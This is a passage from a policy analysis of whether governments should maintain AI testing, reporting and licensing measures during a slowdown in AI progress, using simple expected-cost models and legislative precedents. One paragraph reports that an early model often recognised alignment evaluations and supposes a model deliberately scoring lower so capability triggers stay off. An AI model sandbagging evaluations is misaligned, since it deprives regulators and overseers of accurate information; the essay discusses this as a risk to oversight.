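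A company might also lie when a limit is a real burden. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing by purpose and publish the totals. In their example, research to improve capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing without an agreement to slow down and 20% with one. A company facing that cut might relabel research as customer service. Dean and Larsen think basic logging could not withstand such cheating, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. No one has tested that estimate on a company trying to defeat the audits.

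Outside evaluators have begun to get better access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to let several independent organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. They would check measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. But what they find may not be made public in full. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment, although METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. A legislature can use such conclusions as advice, but a company facing a costly new duty would want to challenge the evidence in court, and a judge would need to see it.

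Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it. If it deliberately scored lower, a capability trigger would stay off when it should switch on, and the flat scores would look like a plateau.

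### Sunset clauses and experimental laws

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen makes the main case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators who respond to a newly recognised risk know very little about it, so they are likely to make mistakes. If the law expires, they have to decide again when they know more. Gersen concludes that temporary laws should be the normal choice for such risks. In the earlier option model, if safeguards were certain to be removable after a year, as they are under a sunset clause that works, the chance of renewed progress needed to justify them was roughly half as high.

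Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also discusses experimental laws. These apply for a limited time to a limited group or place, and end with an evaluation that legislators use to decide whether to extend them to everyone. An experiment should therefore give legislators evidence for their decision, while an expiry date only makes them decide again. A good evaluation compares people under the new law with similar people outside it.

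Comparing jurisdictions to learn how a rule works is difficult for frontier AI, because a few companies sell the same models everywhere. New York's shorter deadline for incident reports is a poor natural experiment, since a company that has prepared a report for New York can send it to California the same day. A government could learn more by varying a rule within each company. For example, it could require outside tests for a random half of new models and compare how many serious faults users find in each half. Companies would probably accept this more readily than testing for all models. The method suits ordinary faults much better than extreme risks, because a catastrophe from an untested model would be unacceptable.

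The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The compute threshold would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

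The seven-year limit has its own weakness, because it could expire during a long lull. A two-year lull would still be under way at expiry only if it began in the programme's last two years, but a six-year lull, about as long as each AI winter, would still be under way if it began any time after the first year. Congress would then have to vote to keep a testing programme that had found little in new models for several years.

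Legislators should often vote to renew the law. Suppose it is due to expire one year after all progress stops. On the assumptions used earlier, there is still a 45% chance that progress will resume within two years. If being unprepared would cost 20, letting the law expire has an expected cost of 9, compared with 2 for keeping it for those two years. Even a 30% chance that legislators fail to renew it would add 2.1 to the expected cost, which is more than the cost of keeping it.

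Legislators can fail to renew a law that almost all of them support. A US programme to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists covered more than 3,000 high-risk sites. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, objected to a quick vote in the Senate. The programme expired within days, although no disaster had discredited it and Congress had not decided that the risk had gone away. Federal inspectors lost their authority to enforce its security rules.

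A scheduled review avoids this kind of accident, because the law continues if nobody acts. But under a lasting plateau, officials could recommend repeal every year while the legislature did nothing, and companies would keep paying to comply. The better default depends on the law. A reporting duty that costs companies little should continue unless legislators end it, but the case for an expiry date is stronger for a waiting period that delays every new model.

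### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. This moratorium was still in the bill when California's expert group on frontier AI published its advice, Government Technology reported that June. The group argued that states could protect consumers while leaving room for federal action. Senators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but the compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

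Unlike a sunset clause, which ends a law, the moratorium's end date would have ended a period of inaction, and there was no review or trigger to end it early. If the moratorium had become law in 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035 unless Congress changed the law. In little more than a year after the vote, the length of tasks the best models could complete rose from about two hours to about a working week.

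The moratorium's supporters had a serious argument that fifty different state laws could burden companies, particularly small ones, and that a national market probably needs national rules. Congress could also have passed its own AI law at any time. On a lasting plateau, the moratorium might have saved money and done little harm. If progress continued, though, it relied on Congress acting quickly, which Congress rarely does. A version that lifted automatically once testers found a specified dangerous ability would have kept most of the benefit for companies without committing to a decade-long policy on the basis of one forecast.

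Later federal proposals deal with the conflict between states differently. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor, a minimum that applies everywhere, and states could add stronger rules if progress sped up. A floor gives companies less certainty than a single national standard, but it lets the fifty state legislatures respond when Congress is slow.

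### Combining triggers with review dates

A sensible design would make a few cheap measures permanent, namely incident reporting and a small government testing team, and add expensive ones only when needed. The permanent measures would cover any developer above a low computing threshold, and officials could add a model below it if tests showed it was dangerous, as the European Commission can. The expensive measures, such as mandatory outside tests or a waiting period before release, would begin when government testers found a specified ability in any company's model, including models used only internally.

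Those duties should take effect quickly and lapse slowly. If a single test result could end or restore a duty, companies would face constant changes, and a misleading result could remove protection when it was needed. Legislators could review each duty every two years, and it would stay in force if they failed to vote. A duty would expire automatically only after capability had stayed flat for a set time. On the earlier assumptions, that time should be about six years for a safeguard that would prevent all of the harm, and about twenty months for one that would prevent a quarter of it.

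A law that lapses automatically when AI progress stalls could be ended by its own effects. State senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would limit the share of computing that companies can spend on AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill, also describes possible absolute limits on capability, with the government deciding how they change over time. If such limits held capability flat, an automatic expiry rule would count that as a plateau and remove them. A law like SB 27 would need a different test for lapsing, such as whether companies could show that they could control stronger models.

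Letting officials move the limits avoids some of the problems of a fixed number, but companies would then lobby the officials instead. They would lobby hardest just before a costly duty was due to begin, when it would have few defenders because nobody could yet point to a harm it had prevented. Legislators can also repeal a trigger as easily as they wrote it. An early version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

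Dormant duties also need people who can carry them out. If a government dismisses its testers during a decade of slow AI progress, there may be nobody left to run the tests when the law requires them again. Even a law that takes effect promptly could fall behind in a fast recovery. If testers took one month to confirm a dangerous ability and companies had three more to comply, the length of tasks AI could handle would double in those four months at the pace of early 2026. If it were doubling every two months, it would quadruple.

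## Is the case for keeping preparedness overstated?

The case for keeping preparedness is probably overstated for licensing and limits on training, which are hard to remove, can hold back large benefits and give governments a lot of power. Those objections mostly don't apply to testing teams and reporting duties, but a government that could rebuild these quickly would have less reason to keep them through a slowdown.

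### Rules that outlive their reasons

American nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that regulation held back. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. A learning curve is the fall in costs as an industry gains experience. Suppose each doubling of the total number of reactors built cuts the cost of the next one by 20%. An industry that stops at 10 reactors instead of building 80 misses three doublings, so its reactors cost almost twice as much as they could have.

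No American nuclear reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Winter and Bullock accept that overregulation arguably deprived the country of cheap, clean electricity. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented.

Rules can make a slowdown last. Orders for American nuclear reactors had already fallen in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Safety rules became much stricter after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and probably helped turn the slump into a standstill that lasted several decades. If a government kept a licensing system through an AI slowdown, the system could similarly discourage the new methods that would have ended the slowdown, and officials would see a plateau without realising they had prolonged it.

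Winter and Bullock reply that the nuclear age also produced weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy. They add that people who want to leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will ever become that powerful. This is a good answer while AI is advancing quickly, but it would be weaker in a long lull, when such doubts would look much more reasonable.

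Rules tend to last. Kohli (2017), in *Reducing regulatory burden on business*, cites a finding that 67% of the sections in the US Code of Federal Regulations had never changed since agencies first wrote them. The Mercatus Center's *The Impossibility of Comprehending, or Even Reading, All Federal Regulations* reports that the code grew from 35.4 million words in 1970 to 104.6 million in 2016. But an unchanged section may be working well, and the code can grow even when agencies repeal many rules, if they write more new ones. Wagner, West and colleagues, in *Dynamic Rulemaking*, studied 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three agencies, or about 2.5 per rule. They found that agencies have various reasons to update their rules even when no law requires a review, though an update can tighten a rule as easily as loosen it.

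Close votes provide better evidence, because a measure that barely passes is probably much like one that barely fails. In a sample of American state referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, just under 80% of the measures that passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. Passing therefore raised a measure's chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points, apparently because people stopped paying attention to the issue.

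This is a good reason to fear that an AI licensing law would outlive its purpose. It is also a good reason to fear repeal, since most of the measures that barely failed were still not in force a century later. If a legislature drops a reporting law during a lull, a later legislature may not bring it back.

Some forms of preparedness are easier to end than others. A testing institute closes when its funding ends, but reporting duties can linger much longer. San Francisco needed an ordinance of more than 350 pages to cut about a third of the reports its laws required.

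Winter and Bullock also discuss the worry that regulators with a hammer will "hallucinate nails". A testing institute with few new models to test would have a motive to look for other work. They answer that elected politicians should supervise such agencies, and that testing models and collecting information give officials little power to abuse. But even a small risk of overreach matters when the measure costs little. In the earlier example, keeping preparedness for a year before deciding was worthwhile if progress had at least a 5.3% chance of resuming. If keeping it also had a 5% chance of leading to a needless rule that cost 20 units, the threshold would double to 10.5%.

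### If rebuilding is quick

Winter and Bullock describe a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the US government will take over the development of transformative AI. Aschenbrenner thinks this could start in 2027 or 2028 and cost trillions of dollars. A government capable of that could presumably also hire testers when it needed them. Britain set up its institute in under a year, and American officials finished a framework for reviewing new models in two months. If governments can move this fast, they could avoid paying to maintain preparedness during a slowdown and still respond in time.

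Let r be the chance that a government that has dismantled its preparedness can rebuild it in time to prevent the whole loss of 20. Dismantling then has an expected cost of 20p(1 − r), where p is the chance that progress resumes. Keeping preparedness for a year and then deciding still costs 1 + p, so it is cheaper when

p > 1/(20(1 − r) − 1).

This assumes that rebuilding is free. If each attempt costs 3 units whether or not it succeeds, the threshold is lower.

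| Chance of rebuilding in time | Threshold if rebuilding is free | Threshold if an attempt costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no attempt) | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 11% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 100% | 25% |

If rebuilding is free, a 50% chance of doing it in time roughly doubles the probability of renewed progress needed to justify keeping preparedness. With a 90% chance, keeping preparedness yields no net saving even if progress is certain to resume. People who think dismantling is much the worse mistake therefore have to show that rebuilding is slow or expensive, not just that the danger is large.

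Using an average value of r makes dismantling look safer than it is, because rebuilding is most likely to fail when progress returns fastest. Suppose an unprepared government would lose 10 units in a slow recovery and 30 in a fast one, and its chance of rebuilding in time is 80% in the slow recovery and 20% in the fast one. If the two recoveries are equally likely, the average loss is 20 and the average chance of rebuilding is 50%, which gives an expected loss of 10. The true figure is 13, because most of the loss comes from the fast recovery. If rebuilding is free, the threshold falls from 11% to 8.3%.

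Winter and Bullock compare the government in Aschenbrenner's scenario to a student pulling an all-nighter before an exam. They argue that even a crash programme would go better if officials already had qualified staff and good information. The American response of 2026 fits this view because it relied on an existing law and on testers who already knew the companies' models.

Still, the possibility of rebuilding preparedness quickly is a serious objection to keeping all of it. A government that kept its experienced testers and incident reports, the hardest parts to replace, could let much of the rest go.

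### Benefits that delay would forgo

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has argued for decades that innovators should not need permission to create something new. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the precautionary approach "mother, may I". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, draws on Thierer's 2014 book, which criticises policy driven by "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios". The article argues that legislators more often act without enough justification than with it.

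An essay in Communications of the ACM applies Thierer's idea to AI and warns that precaution could deprive people of life-saving benefits. It argues that people imagine disasters more easily than benefits, so caution appeals to them more than it should. Sunstein had almost the opposite worry, that people neglect unlikely catastrophes and politicians put off paying to prevent them. Both could be right, since a vivid danger may frighten voters briefly before governments stop funding its prevention.

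A reply in Lawfare argues that regulating a technology with a real risk of catastrophe can be justified even if nobody can measure the risk. This is reasonable, but the article supports it with maximin, the rule in Savage's ladder example, which doesn't account for growing evidence of a plateau.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the benefits look far larger. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might develop medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence had a probability x of killing everyone at once, people could expect to live

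(1 − x) × 1,400 years,

which is more than 40 for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. Later models in the paper account for safety research, people's preference for earlier benefits, and their reluctance to gamble the life they already have. In many of these models, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the actual system to study.

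In his paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. Future generations might lose very little from a delay but would lose everything if humanity died out. He accepts that a breakthrough in slowing ageing without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer, but he does not estimate how likely one is. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

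Bostrom's analysis of safety tests is more useful to a government than the 97% figure. In the model, the chance that a new system causes a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk before testing is 50%. If the risk stays the same while researchers test the system, one pass lowers that average to about 20% and one failure raises it to about 80%. Testing lets decision-makers launch safer systems sooner and hold back dangerous ones for longer, but Bostrom adds that it helps only if they let the results change their decisions. Someone who accepts most of the case for speed could therefore still want a good government testing team.

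Delay gives up these benefits mainly if progress resumes, because on a lasting plateau there is no superintelligence to delay. Let F be the benefit that a rule would forgo then. The probability of resumption needed to justify keeping the rule for two years becomes K/(eL − F), where K is the rule's other drawbacks, L is the loss from being unprepared and e is the share of that loss the rule averts. If K is 2, L is 20 and e is 0.5, this threshold is 20% when F is zero and 50% when F is 6. If F is above 8, the rule is not worth keeping at any probability. F could easily be that large for a limit on training, but it is close to zero for a reporting duty.

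### Warnings that do not come true

Bostrom also lists ways a campaign to pause AI could backfire. A pause might come too early, leading people to decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Or governments might ignore the campaign, no catastrophe might follow, and those who gave the warning would lose credibility. Leicht made a similar prediction about plateaus. Bostrom does not estimate how much a failed warning would reduce trust.

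In principle, a period without an AI disaster should at first do little damage to the credibility of forecasters who warned of one. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10% a year and another at 1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. The listener should give the first forecaster a 48% chance of being right after one year without a disaster, and 28% after ten. But a forecaster who said disaster was certain within a year should lose all credibility if the year passes without one.

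Politicians may be much less patient than this listener. Suppose officials respond to enough of an institute's warnings to avert half of the loss of 20. The threshold for keeping the institute for two years, at a cost of 2, is then 20%. If repeated false alarms make officials respond half as often, the threshold rises to 40%. The threshold for keeping an incident-reporting law can rise for the same reason.

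This problem is fairly easy to remedy. A testing team does not need to predict when a catastrophe will happen to report that a model can break into a company's network. It can also report that this year's models are no more dangerous than last year's. An institute that openly confirmed a lull would be easier to believe when it later reported that the lull was over.

### Power for large companies and the state

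Compliance favours big companies because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. Legislators can exempt small developers, as California does from most of SB 53.

Exemptions help much less with licensing. A company that already has a licence benefits when others can't get one, so it may lobby to keep the system after the danger has passed. Hall blames special interests, as well as activists and officials, for delaying several technologies. Keeping licensing would be especially harmful during a plateau, when smaller companies would otherwise have time to catch up with the leaders and push prices down.

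Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more worried about government power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities from the public would have to restrict downloadable models, and then public access to the models that companies run themselves. They ask whether it would also restrict researchers' movement. They fear "a permanent expansion of government powers", because AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses.

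Their main precedent is encryption. The US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent shows that governments can restrict a very useful technology out of fear, but also that such restrictions can end, so "permanent" is a little too strong.

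Winter and Bullock take the danger seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their programme. They argue that many other measures help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them, and they can think of few ways to abuse the ability to test AI models. Carlsmith distinguishes one company slowing down alone from an agreement that makes every developer slow down. The pressure to centralise power comes mostly from the agreement, because somebody has to enforce it.

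Dismantling preparedness would also leave the state's most forceful powers in place, since the June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on an older export-control law.

### Resilience as an alternative

Preparing for advanced AI can also take attention away from AI systems already in use. An institute that concentrates on next year's models may do little for a hospital that criminals are attacking with this year's. Kapoor and Narayanan would put *resilience* first, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who report flaws. They also recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

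Kapoor and Narayanan base much of their case on the history of cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match, and anyone could download many of these tools. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools became an important part of defence. They admit that the internet's early years were much rougher, when 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, and think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

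Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026) adds an economic argument. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, so what matters is the benefit left after subtracting the losses they cause. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse. Another starts two years later and gains the same amount each year but loses only 20. After the eighth year, the second country has the larger total. The numbers are invented, but the second country's advantage does not depend on AI continuing to improve, so resilience could be worthwhile on a plateau too.

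Resilience is a good alternative to licensing and release restrictions, but it is a poor reason to close a testing institute, because defenders need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan include early warning systems in their own plan, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote earlier for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls on governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

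Resilience is also hard to achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that it needs many organisations to work together and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. A government could cut its testing budget, promise to spend the money on hospitals' defences, and end up with neither the tests nor the defences. If AI has stalled for good, though, they are probably right that most new money should go to resilience, because testing unchanging models reveals less each year while hospitals still need protection.

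### The problem of hindsight

By December 2026, the plateau scares of 2024 and 2025 had proved to be false alarms. That makes preparedness look wise, but it is weak evidence about the next scare. If half of all scares were genuine, two in a row would be false 25% of the time. If only a tenth were genuine, this would happen 81% of the time. The two false alarms therefore favour the lower figure by about three to one. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because both scares came within a year of each other, during the same boom, and both reflected disappointment with pre-training. They also provide no evidence about the loss from being unprepared, which arises only when a government dismantles its safeguards and progress then resumes.

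Opponents of regulation benefit from hindsight too. Nuclear power looks like a missed opportunity partly because people now know how much safer it has been than coal. Regulators in the 1970s had less evidence for comparing the two. Winter and Bullock contrast the American government's successful hands-off approach to the early internet with its Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. But they also credit the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with reversing that damage. Early regulation can therefore look wise or foolish depending on whether a person picks the ozone case or the nuclear one.

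### Which measures the objections reach

The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Objection | Licensing and training limits | Government testing team | Reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules are hard to remove | Strong | Weak, because funding needs renewal | Moderate, but the cost is low |
| Rebuilding may be quick | Moderate, if a draft law is ready | Weak for staff, strong for software | Moderate, but lost data stay lost |
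| Delay forgoes benefits | Strong | Weak | Very weak |
| Failed warnings cost credibility | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Large companies or the state gain power | Strong | Weak | Weak, if small companies are exempt |
| Resilience is a better use of effort | Strong | Moderate on a long plateau | Weak |

Even an inexpensive measure may not be worth keeping if several moderate objections apply at once. For example, the reporting duty costs 0.1 units over two years and averts 5% of a loss of 20 units, so its threshold is 10%. On the earlier assumptions about how long lulls last, a government should keep it through about six years without progress. If the government has an even chance of restoring the duty in time at no cost, the threshold rises to 20% and the period shortens to a little over four years. If officials have also become half as likely to act on the reports, the threshold rises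 to 40% and the government should drop the duty after about twenty months.
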